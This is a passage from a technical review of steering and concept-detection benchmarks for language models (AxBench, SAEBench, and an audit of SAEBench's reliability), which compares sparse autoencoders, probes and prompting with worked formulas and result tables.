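At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, SSV has the second-highest detection AUROC (0.950, behind ReFT-r1) but a steering score of only 0.001. This is the oddest result, because SSV's training only makes the positive answers more likely, which one would expect to produce a good steering vector and a mediocre detector.

Wu and colleagues' only explanation concerns the vector's length, or norm. They fix the length at 1 for the other directions they learn, to match the SAEs, but exempt SSV because it was hard to steer with under that constraint. The difficulty makes sense because SSV adds w during training with no multiplier. The length of w alone therefore sets the steering strength, and a vector of length 1 may be too short to change the answer.

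Removing the constraint may have caused a different problem. If AxBench applies its steering formula to SSV as written, the length of w counts twice, once in the highest activation that goes into α and again when α multiplies w. Suppose w has length 5 and its highest dot product with a hidden state is 200. A steering factor of 1 then adds 200w, although training added only w. Such a large addition would probably ruin the text. This is an inference from the formulas, but it would explain how a vector that worked in training could score almost zero in the test. ReFT-r1 avoids the mismatch because its training multiplies w by the vector's activations, much as the test does.

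The tuning may also have hurt SSV, because Wu and colleagues chose each method's training settings by its detection score and could have passed over settings that would have produced a better steering vector. For both reasons, SSV's 0.026 is weak evidence against training a vector to steer, and later work has had better results. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports AxBench scores of 0.736 and 0.821 for vectors trained with a language-modelling objective and an additional joint training scheme.

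### Detection when the concept is rare

Because AUROC can overstate how useful a detector is when few texts contain the concept, Wu and colleagues also report F1. This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of texts with the concept that the detector flags). They computed it on a balanced test set and again after adding 3,600 negative texts, which left about 1% positives. In both cases they used the threshold with the highest F1. These are the averages over the four sites, calculated from the published values:

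| Method | F1, half positive | F1, about 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Bag of words | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| SSV | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Prompting | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| SAE | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| LAT | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| PCA | 0.74 | 0.11 |

The ranking of methods changes little when the concept is rare, as Wu and colleagues note, but the gaps between scores widen. DiffMean's lead over prompting grows from 0.04 on the balanced set to 0.27. An F1 of 0.75 is still far from reliable. If precision and recall are equal, a quarter of the detector's flags are false, and it misses a quarter of the texts that contain the concept.

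The balanced scores at the bottom of the table look better than they are. A detector that flags every text in a half-positive set gets an F1 of 0.67, so SAE and PCA, at 0.74, do only slightly better. The SAE result is also disappointing because a latent is inactive on most tokens, which should limit false positives, yet its F1 falls to 0.28.

On AxBench's concept detection task, a classifier that counts words does better than asking GPT-4o-mini whether the concept is present. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o-mini's ratings take only three values, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. But the classifier also learns from the benchmark's training texts, so it can pick up differences in style between the two models that wrote them. GPT-4o-mini judges each text without that training. If some of the detection scores depend on style, we would expect the classifier to do better.

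### Win rates

Wu and colleagues compare each method with the basic SAE method concept by concept, because an average doesn't show whether a method is slightly better on most concepts or much better on a few. A tie counts as half a win. Prompting wins 94.5% of these comparisons, LoReFT 89.0%, full fine-tuning 88.8%, LoRA 82.5%, ReFT-r1 81.8% and DiffMean 58.7%. The rest fall below 50%: SAE-A at 48.8%, LAT at 45.8%, PCA at 43.1%, the probe at 43.0% and SSV at 34.3%.

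In their text, Wu and colleagues give 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for DiffMean, which doesn't match the averages in their results table, used above. Stanford NLP's public leaderboard, which also lists later methods, has a steering column labelled "win rate" that actually contains overall scores.

Ties pull all the win rates toward 50%, and they must be very common. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, SSV's average score is 0.001. With five test answers per concept, a method that scores above 0 on a concept averages at least 0.2 on it, so SSV scored above 0 on at most three of the 500 concepts. Yet its win rate against the SAE method is 32.0%. Nearly all of that must come from ties at 0, which each count as half a win, so the SAE method also scored 0 on more than 60% of the concepts. It averaged about 0.4 on the rest. DiffMean's modest win rate therefore partly reflects how often both it and the SAE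 method failed.

### The steering factor, the layer and the size of the model

Wu and colleagues also plot the concept score against the instruction score as the steering factor rises. With every method, stronger steering makes the answers less relevant to the request. At the earlier layer of each model, the concept score first rises and then falls, perhaps because the text becomes too garbled to express anything. At the later layers, it rises more or less steadily.

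At all four sites, ReFT-r1 has a higher concept score than the other directions at any given instruction score, so choosing a different steering factor from among those tested would not have let them catch up.

DiffMean and ReFT-r1 steer better from the earlier layer. At the later layer, DiffMean scores 0.119 lower on the smaller model and 0.164 lower on the larger, and ReFT-r1 scores 0.124 and 0.229 lower. Prompting doesn't use a layer, so its two scores on the same model differ only because of chance and the different sets of 500 concepts. That difference, a rough estimate of the noise, is 0.033 on the smaller model and 0.003 on the larger, well below the drops for DiffMean and ReFT-r1.

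Detection scores do not follow this pattern. The probe's AUROC stays between 0.933 and 0.946 in every setting, while ReFT-r1 has both its best and its worst AUROC on the larger model, 0.966 at layer 20 and 0.869 at layer 31.

Prompting has a bigger advantage over activation steering on the larger model, where its average score rises from 0.71 to 1.07. The activation steering methods show no similar gain. DiffMean stays at 0.24, the SAE method stays at about 0.16, and ReFT-r1 falls from 0.57 to 0.52. A plausible reason is that a more capable model follows written instructions better, but this ability doesn't help when steering makes a fixed change to its activations. Two models from one family are not enough to establish a trend.

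The mismatch between base and instruction-tuned models on Gemma-2-2B is unlikely to be the main reason for the SAEs' poor results. Gemma-2-9B doesn't have this mismatch, yet its SAE detection scores are lower, at 0.631 and 0.659 against 0.735 and 0.755 for Gemma-2-2B. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch, though, because the concept lists for Gemma-2-9B come from dictionaries of about 131,000 latents and those for Gemma-2-2B from dictionaries of about 16,000.

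### Adding a latent or clamping it

Wu and colleagues also tested whether SAEs would steer better with clamping, the method used in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, than with addition. Clamping gave an average steering score of 0.088, about half the 0.165 from addition, so the choice of addition doesn't explain why SAEs do badly in AxBench.

The size of the difference is puzzling because, for the same target value, the two operations differ only on the few tokens where the latent is already active. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers implemented clamping.

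### How Wu and colleagues interpret the results

Wu and colleagues conclude that steering through activations is still far behind prompting and fine-tuning, which they call sobering. In a plain-language summary for the conference, they write that good prompts steer most reliably, "with full model retraining close behind". That fairly describes the scores on Gemma-2-2B, but they didn't test full fine-tuning on the larger model, where prompting did best.

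Wu and colleagues are more hopeful about ReFT-r1. They call it competitive on both tasks and suggest that learning to detect and steer together may be the way to make progress. Whether it is competitive at steering depends on the model. ReFT-r1 reaches 80% of prompting's score on Gemma-2-2B but only 48% on Gemma-2-9B, where they call it significantly behind.

ReFT-r1 is also cheap. In a separate test on ten concepts, Wu and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 6 to 144 and found that performance levels off. Even with all 144 examples, 16,000 concepts would cost roughly $130 at their estimate of $0.008 per concept. They trained ReFT-r1 and DiffMean dictionaries of about that size and released them as replacements for SAEs. Unlike SAEs, these dictionaries require someone to name the concepts in advance, but new concepts can be added later without retraining the rest. Wu and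 colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

Wu and colleagues' main caveat is that Neuronpedia's token-level labels caused at least part of the poor SAE performance, and they suggest repeating the test with better labels. The results for SAE-A, which they included partly to get around this problem, give some reason to doubt that better labels would be enough, since a latent that matched the concept far better in the detection test steered no better. *Steering LLMs?*, which describes itself as a partial rebuttal, argues that the original results understated SAE performance and that SAEs can come close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA.

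## SAEBench: its eight measures and how reliable they are

AxBench's SAEs all came from one collection, Gemma Scope, so its results don't show whether a different kind of SAE would have done better. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare different kinds of SAE. They released it in March 2025 and presented it at the same conference as AxBench.

SAEBench trained more than 200 SAEs on activations from a middle layer of each of two open models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, and bases its main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the average number of latents active on a token (L0) ranges from 20 to about 1,000. Every SAE saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences in score.

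The SAEs come in seven designs. The ReLU SAE is the basic one described earlier, with a penalty that pushes most latents to zero. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the k most active latents on each token. BatchTopK applies the same limit across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, Gated SAEs change the structure of the network, and P-Annealing changes the loss.

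The seventh design, Matryoshka, matters most for the results. It uses BatchTopK but nests smaller dictionaries inside the full one. With ĥ_m as the activation rebuilt from only the first m latents, training minimises

Σ_m ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

over several values of m, such as 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. Because the early latents have to rebuild the activation without help from the later ones, they tend to learn common, general concepts and leave the specific ones to the rest of the dictionary.

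### What each measure does to the activations

Karvonen and colleagues group their eight measures under concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction and feature disentanglement (whether separate concepts have separate latents). For comparing detection with steering, it is more useful to sort them by whether they change the activations and by what produces the score:

| Measure | Change to the activations | Source of the score |
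|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | None | A classifier that reads a few latents |
| Feature absorption | None | Which latents carry a known concept |
| Automated interpretability | None | A language model's guesses about when a latent is active |
| Loss recovered | Replaced by the SAE's reconstruction | The model's next-token predictions |
| RAVEL | Some latents take their values from another text | The model's answers to factual prompts |
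| Unlearning | Some latents clamped to negative values | The model's answers to exam questions |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Some latents set to zero | A separate classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Some latents set to zero | Several separate classifiers |

None of these tests steers the model toward a concept while it writes freely, and none compares an SAE with a prompt or a fine-tuned model. A good SAEBench result therefore doesn't predict how an SAE would do in AxBench's steering test. RAVEL and unlearning are the closest to that test, since they edit activations and then score the model's answers.

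Loss recovered measures how much of the model's predictive performance the SAE's reconstruction preserves. The score is (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀), where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero, and H* is its loss with the reconstruction in place of the activation. For example, if the losses were 2 normally, 10 with zeros and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the score would be 0.95.

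In the automated interpretability measure, GPT-4o-mini writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate the latent, and the score depends on how accurate the predictions are. Ten of the 14 are random texts, which rarely activate any given latent. If the score is plain accuracy, a judge that always answered "no" would get about 0.71, so the useful range would run only from about 0.71 to 1.

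### Sparse probing and feature absorption

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can detect a named concept. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, including identifying the profession in a short biography, the topic of a news article, the programming language of a file and the sentiment of a product review.

Take the task of telling whether a text is in French. The SAE encodes each token of the training texts, and the procedure averages each latent's activation over the tokens of a text. For every latent i it then computes

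|mean zᵢ on French texts − mean zᵢ on other texts|

and keeps the k latents with the largest difference. A logistic regression learns to classify the texts from those k numbers alone, and its accuracy on 1,000 new texts is the score. Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on k = 1, where the classifier amounts to a threshold on one latent.

This resembles SAE-A in AxBench, which also uses labels to find the best latent in the dictionary. The selection rule here is cruder because it doesn't account for how much a latent's values vary. A latent that averages 9 on French texts and 6 on the others is chosen over one that averages 2 and 0, even if the first latent's values overlap heavily between the groups and the second's separate them perfectly.

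Feature absorption is one way an SAE latent can fail as a detector. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate both a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent. But training rewards the SAE for using few latents, and it can use one fewer by building the mammal content into the "pig" latent and leaving the "mammal" latent inactive on pigs. The "mammal" latent then looks like a mammal detector but unpredictably misses some mammals. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" latent that is active on 95% of the tokens that start with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

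They measure absorption on first letters because the right answer is always known. A linear probe on the model's activations supplies a direction p for each letter, and sparse probing finds the main latents for it. Each active latent contributes zᵢ(dᵢ · p) to the letter's direction. On tokens where the main latents fall short, the absorption score is

(contribution of other latents) / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents).

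If the main latent contributes 2 and the others together contribute 6, the score is 0.75. SAEBench reports one minus the average score, so higher is better.

An earlier version of this measure also checked whether removing the absorbing latents changed the model's answers to spelling questions. Karvonen and colleagues dropped the check because the effect always falls to zero in later layers. By then the model has moved the information about the letter to the last token of the prompt, so editing the original token comes too late. A probe can still read the letter at the original token, so the revised measure works at every layer. This is an example of a concept that can be detected at one place in the model but not controlled from there.

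### RAVEL and unlearning

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of whether a method can change one fact about a thing without changing the others. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city's attributes include its country, continent and language.

Suppose the aim is to find the latents that represent a city's country. The model reads "Paris is in the country of" and would normally answer "France". It also reads a sentence about Tokyo that doesn't mention Japan, such as "Tokyo is a large city". The SAE encodes the last token of each city's name. A mask then decides, for each latent, which city's value to use:

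zᵢ = mᵢ zᵢ(Tokyo) + (1 − mᵢ) zᵢ(Paris), with mᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

The SAE rebuilds an activation from this mixture, which goes back into the model at "Paris", and the model completes the prompt. If the mask selects the right latents, the model now answers "Japan". With the same edit, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

Huang and colleagues score the two requirements separately. Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to Tokyo's value. Isolation is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The disentanglement score is their average:

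Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Isolation).

A method that changes nothing scores about 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolation, and one that swaps everything scores roughly the reverse. Both have a disentanglement score near 0.5, which is therefore the baseline for comparison. A perfect score of 1 may be impossible. A city's country determines its continent, so a model that really represented Paris as being in Japan should also place it in Asia, but RAVEL would count that as a failure of Isolation. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be separable in a given model.

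Huang and colleagues point out that most possible edits give a model's activations values that no input would produce. Unlike activation addition, RAVEL's swap avoids this by copying values that the model computed for another text. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment, by contrast, pushed a latent to ten times its highest observed value. RAVEL's edits are therefore better evidence about how the model normally uses a latent, but less informative about what happens under a strong push. The model's answers are also only a word or so long, too short to show the loss of fluency and relevance that AxBench penalises.

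SAEBench uses two of RAVEL's five entity types, cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each. Huang and colleagues picked an SAE's latents with a linear classifier, which is a detection criterion. SAEBench instead trains the mask over latents to raise Cause and Isolation directly, using 7,000 examples. Its RAVEL score therefore measures how well a dictionary can do with latents chosen for their effect.

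The unlearning test measures how well an SAE can be used to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. It compares how often each latent is active on texts about that subject and on Wikipedia text, discards latents that are active too often on Wikipedia, and keeps the 10 or 20 that are active most often on the biology texts. Whenever one of these becomes active, the test clamps it to a negative value between −25 and −200. With a good SAE, the model then fails multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology while its accuracy on history, geography, computer science and human aging stays above 99%.

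The unlearning score is the best result among 16 combinations of settings that meet this condition, so a lucky combination can raise it. It also depends on one set of questions, because Gemma-2-2B scored too low on the other unlearning datasets for a further drop to mean much.

### SCR and TPP

SCR starts from a flawed classifier. A linear classifier trained to recognise profession using only biographies of male professors and female nurses will also use gender, since both separate the two groups equally well. It will then make many mistakes on a balanced test set that also has female professors and male nurses.

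The procedure now looks for the latents that represent gender. It trains another probe to predict gender, ranks the latents by how much they contribute to that probe's predictions, and sets the top N to zero. The flawed classifier then reads the edited activations. If the zeroed latents held the information about gender and nothing about profession, its accuracy should rise. The score is

SCR = (A_edited − A_flawed) / (A_ideal − A_flawed),

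where A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier that learned the profession directly. If the flawed classifier gets 70% right, the ideal one 95%, and the edit brings the flawed one up to 80%, then SCR is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4.

TPP extends the idea to groups of classes that have no built-in correlation, such as professions, with a separate probe for each class. Zeroing the latents for "dentist" should reduce the accuracy of the dentist probe but not of the probes for accountants and architects. If the dentist probe loses 20 points of accuracy and the others lose 3 on average, TPP is 0.17.

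Karvonen and colleagues based both measures on zeroing latents because they consider it a stricter test than steering. Pushing a few latents hard can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others, whereas zeroing removes a concept only if it includes all the latents that carry it. This makes zeroing a good way to test whether a dictionary keeps concepts apart. A dictionary with a low SCR score may still steer well, since steering needs only one latent that works.

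SCR and TPP are also limited as evidence about control, because the edited activation goes to a linear classifier that the researchers trained and never through the rest of the model. This makes both tests fast. A high score shows that the chosen latents contain what a probe can read about gender, but it doesn't show whether the model uses those latents when it writes about nurses. Only RAVEL and unlearning test anything like this.

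### Which designs did best

The ReLU SAE has the most uneven results. Among dictionaries with 65,000 latents, ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active latents per token scored highest on sparse probing with one latent. But every other design beat ReLU on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. An SAE design can therefore provide the best single-latent detectors and still be the worst at separating concepts, which is similar to what AxBench found for linear probes.

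With between 40 and 200 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs lead on RAVEL, SCR and TPP as well as on sparse probing and absorption, so good detection and clean intervention can evidently go together. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstruct activations better, however, and above 200 active latents the Matryoshka advantage often disappears. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs have no advantage on SCR, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model's weaker representations of concepts such as professions.

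The best number of active latents also depends on the measure. SAEs score better on RAVEL and TPP with more than 400, but often do best on sparse probing and SCR with a moderate number. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an SAE limited to a few active latents has to pack several concepts into each, which makes the concepts harder to separate. They recommend 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise and argue against combining the eight measures into one score.

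Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, and their latents are easier to describe. But for most designs, SCR and absorption get worse as the dictionary grows, with Matryoshka again the exception. One proposed explanation is feature splitting. A small dictionary may have one latent for gender, while a large one has separate latents for gender in different contexts, so zeroing a fixed number of latents removes less of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues tried zeroing different numbers of latents, from 5 to 500, but most larger dictionaries still scored worse.

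SAEBench also tests the Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover several layers. Sparse probing scores rise at later layers. Unlearning works best at earlier ones and scores close to zero at the latest layer tested in each model, regardless of dictionary size. In AxBench, DiffMean and ReFT-r1 also steered better from the earlier layer, but detection didn't follow that pattern. Late layers may be good for reading concepts but poor for intervening, because few layers remain to act on a change.

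### The baselines

Karvonen and colleagues compare sparse probing with a classifier that uses single entries of the residual stream instead of SAE latents. It reaches an accuracy of 65%, and all the SAEs do clearly better. This is a low bar, because individual entries have no special meaning if concepts are directions, and nobody who wanted a detector would restrict it to one entry. A probe that can use the whole vector does far better. In a side experiment on another model, Pythia-1B, such a probe reached 94%, and it reached 84% even on a copy of the model with random weights.

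SAEBench acknowledges that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks. On RAVEL, its appendix reports a score of 0.87 for a method that learns from labelled examples which subspace of the activations to swap. A standard Gemma Scope SAE scores about 0.71. A useless method would score 0.5, so the SAE's gain over that score is a little over half the supervised method's. The comparison isn't quite even, because the supervised method has more parameters and trained for ten passes over the data, while the SAE's mask trained for two.

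Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison for detection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, some hard, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They trained probes on SAE latents and ordinary probes on raw activations, both from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

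A study that tries many SAEs and settings can easily find some SAE that wins on some task. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method for each task by its AUROC on validation data, as someone who hadn't seen the test data would have to. They first chose among five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the test AUROC improved. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

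SAE probes brought no average improvement when Kantamneni and colleagues trained them on as few as two examples, on data with anywhere from 5% to 95% positives, or with up to half the labels flipped. SAEs might be expected to help more in these conditions, because if a latent already represents the right concept, a probe should need few examples to find it and be less misled by wrong labels. The researchers also tested eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, and SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these.

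The probes failed on changed texts partly because they relied on irrelevant latents. In a task about whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", the eight chosen latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC by 0.024. This repair is easier than it would be with an ordinary probe, which has no readable parts. But the repaired probe still had to be compared with logistic regression, and the researchers found that simple baselines could provide many of the same insights.

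These results agree with AxBench, where the best latent for each concept came close to a linear probe on detection but did not beat it. They also mean that someone who only needs a detector would normally do better with a probe than with even the top-ranked SAE in SAEBench's sparse probing measure.

### An audit of the measures

Chanin (2026), who co-wrote SAEBench, examined in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* whether the benchmark's scores are reliable enough for the comparisons researchers base on them. The audit covers sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and a newer probing test that SAEBench adopted from Kantamneni and colleagues, along with their 113 datasets. It leaves out absorption and unlearning.

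The simplest check is to score the same SAE several times. Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, which affects things like text sampling and probe training. Since the SAE stays the same, any spread in the scores is noise from the test. If a single score has standard deviation s, the difference between the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, has standard deviation s√2. Because s is estimated from only five runs, that difference must exceed about 3.93s to be significant at the 5% level.

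| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113-dataset probing, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
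| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP with 50 latents has a standard deviation of 23% of its mean, so one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another for a single run of each to distinguish them. The 113-dataset test and RAVEL's disentanglement score vary far less.

RAVEL's disentanglement score, the average of Cause and Isolation, varies by only 0.001 from run to run, although Cause and Isolation each vary by about 0.02. That can happen only if one rises when the other falls. Each training run of the mask seems to result in a different balance between changing the target fact and protecting the others. The disentanglement score is reliable because these changes cancel out in the average, but Cause, which measures how often an edit has its intended effect, is much less so.

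Chanin next followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens, assuming that a measure of quality should rise as an SAE trains. Most of the measures did. TPP rose when ten or fewer latents were zeroed but fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more were. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at every number of latents tried. With ten latents zeroed, it fell by 0.065 per billion training tokens for one and 0.033 for the other.

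SCR could fall during training even if the measure is sound, because training might split concepts over more latents. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is why SCR falls for larger dictionaries. Testing whether the measure is sound requires SAEs whose true quality is known.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) replaces the language model with a formula that generates activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature has a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and each activation is the sum of the few dozen features that are active. Many features form hierarchies, so that one can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Researchers train an SAE on these activations without giving it access to the features, and can then check what it has found against them.

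For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data. He scored their true quality by how closely the decoder vectors match the real feature directions and by how accurately the latents fire when their features are active. He then correlated both scores with results from synthetic versions of the SAEBench tests. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real text, so this check doesn't apply to them.

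Sparse probing is a fairly good measure of how closely an SAE's directions match the true ones, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for features and combinations of features that the dictionary can represent. For SCR, the correlation is 0.65 with ten latents zeroed but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tend to get lower scores at the larger number. Even with ten latents, SCR ranked an ideal SAE, built by hand from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. For TPP with ten latents, the correlation is −0.03. Feature splitting can't explain these results, because an SAE that split its features badly would also match the true directions badly.

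The synthetic data reflects only one guess at what a language model's features are like, and the results depend on that guess. When Chanin changed how often or how strongly features fire, the correlation for SCR with ten latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. These figures are rough because each comes from only five SAEs. But they give no reason to trust SCR on a real model, since nobody knows which of these cases a real model resembles.

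Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ in a single setting. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka variants, each from three random starting points, and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the variant and how much from chance. The variant made a clear difference to only seven of the 34 scores, counting each setting of each test separately. Four of the seven measure reconstruction or the share of latents that are ever active. The other three are RAVEL's disentanglement score and the 113-dataset test with one and with five latents. For those three, the variant explained only about a quarter of the variation.

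The reconstruction measures ranked the four variants in the same order with every random seed, but under several settings of SCR and TPP, a different variant came first with each seed. A single run with those settings would have shown a difference that depended on the seed. This inconsistency would not be a fault in the tests if the variants were about equally good, but the consistent reconstruction rankings suggest that they differ.

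### An SAE that can read but not write

One experiment in Chanin's appendix is directly relevant to how detection relates to steering. He took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder vectors, so that each latent kept its encoder vector but got another latent's decoder vector. A "Golden Gate Bridge" latent, for example, would still activate on text about the bridge, but adding its decoder vector might steer the model toward French. For comparison, he tested an SAE with random weights and the same number of active latents.

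| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| 113-dataset probing | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

With its decoder shuffled, the SAE detects concepts as well as before and its latents are as easy to describe, but it is no better than random weights for changing the model. Its RAVEL score falls well below 0.5, the score of an edit that does nothing, because the scrambled reconstruction also destroys the facts that should stay the same. The three tests in the upper half of the table never use the decoder, so even a good result on them cannot be evidence that an SAE is suitable for steering.

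The random SAE is also a useful reference. It scores 0.74 on both probing tests, which could be mistaken for a weak but meaningful result. Its interpretability score of 0.694 is close to the 0.71 that always answering "no" would score.

SCR and TPP do better in this experiment than in the rest of the audit, since both scores at least change when the decoder is broken. The evidence for TPP is weak, though. Its score drops from 0.046 to 0.004, which isn't far outside the noise, given that the original SAE's score has a standard deviation of 0.029. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either measure. That leaves RAVEL's disentanglement score as the only dependable test he audited that involves an intervention.

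### Which findings hold up

Karvonen and colleagues' central claim, that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better SAE, still holds after the audit, and the synthetic data support it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one at a time, reconstructed the synthetic activations best but recovered the true features poorly. These SAEs apparently reconstruct well by using the small accidental overlaps between feature directions.

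The case for Matryoshka SAEs also holds, but the evidence is weaker than before. Without SCR and TPP, it rests on RAVEL, absorption and sparse probing. The synthetic data again supports it, since Matryoshka SAEs recovered the known features best there, despite poor reconstruction. The designs ranked in the same order when the researchers varied the depth of the hierarchy in the data, which suggests that the result isn't just due to testing a design meant for hierarchies on hierarchical data. Even so, the best SAE reached an F1 of only about 0.88 in detecting the features, against 0.97 for ordinary probes. The features in this data are linear directions by construction, so the shortfall comes from the SAEs and not from a failure of the linear representation hypothesis.

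The finding that larger dictionaries separate concepts worse is much less secure, since it depends mainly on SCR, TPP and absorption. Chanin's repeated runs include two Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes from the same layer. SCR with ten latents zeroed is 0.287 for the one with 16,000 latents and 0.174 for the one with 65,000, a gap too large to be noise. But RAVEL's disentanglement score is 0.696 for the smaller and 0.706 for the larger, so the larger dictionary does slightly better on the more reliable measure. This is a single pair, and the two SAEs may also differ in how many latents are active, but it suggests that the harm from size could partly come from how SCR works.

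The evidence that the ReLU SAE disentangles concepts poorly is stronger than the evidence that it detects them well. It leads in sparse probing, but Karvonen and colleagues note that all the SAEs score within a narrow range on that test, and the audit shows that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to count. The lead may also have little to do with the ReLU design, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents give better probes. On RAVEL, every other design did better than the ReLU SAE, and the disentanglement score is precise enough to detect small differences.

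## Choosing sparse autoencoder features by their effect on the output

AxBench matched latents to concepts by their Neuronpedia labels, which describe what activates a latent. Choosing latents by detection AUROC instead (SAE-A) didn't improve steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) propose choosing latents by their effect on the output, and report that SAEs then steer two to three times better.

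### The input score and the output score

Both scores start from a list L of 20 tokens for each latent, which Arad and colleagues obtain with the logit lens. This technique treats the latent's decoder vector dᵢ as if it were the model's final vector. They normalise dᵢ, take its dot product with the stored vector of every token in the vocabulary, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest results. For a Golden Gate Bridge latent, L might contain "Golden", "bridge" and "Francisco".

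The input score compares L with the tokens that activate the latent. Arad and colleagues take 20 to 100 sentences per latent from Neuronpedia and note the token with the highest activation in each. If T is the collection of these tokens, then

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T).

The output score measures what the latent does to the model's next word. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," once as usual and once with the latent strongly amplified, by ten times the highest activation of any latent on the prompt. For each run they compute

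P = (1 − r/|V|) p,

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from L, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the difference:

S_out = P(latent amplified) − P(unchanged).

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is above 0.99 for any token in the top 2,000. For these tokens, S_out nearly equals the change in p. A score of 0.1 roughly means that amplifying the latent gives one of its 20 tokens a 10% chance of coming next. The calculation takes about six seconds per latent and needs no texts about the concept.

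S_out does not use the Neuronpedia label, so a latent can score high by strongly promoting its own 20 tokens even if its label is wrong. The score also counts only the best token, so it should favour latents that make one word much likelier over those that make many related words slightly likelier. This suits a concept like "hair" better than one like "dishonesty".

### Latents that read one thing and write another

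Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Input scores are high in the first half of the model and output scores are high in the last third, while latents in the middle tend to score low on both. A low output score in a middle layer is ambiguous because the logit lens skips all the layers after dᵢ, so the latent may have an effect that L fails to predict.

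In Gemma-2-2B, a latent in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength hardly changes the text, and at high strength the model repeats "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of "hair". At the right strength, the model continues "She saw a" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair is a mess.

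Arad and colleagues report that few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. They don't give a percentage, but most latents in their scatter plot lie close to one axis or the other. Even latents that score high on both can steer unhelpfully. One has "contact" at the top of its token list, an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22, but the steered text keeps repeating "lenses". Another, for "missions", produces "statement". These latents seem to promote the word that usually follows the concept. They pass an output-score filter because "lenses" and "statement" are further down their lists.

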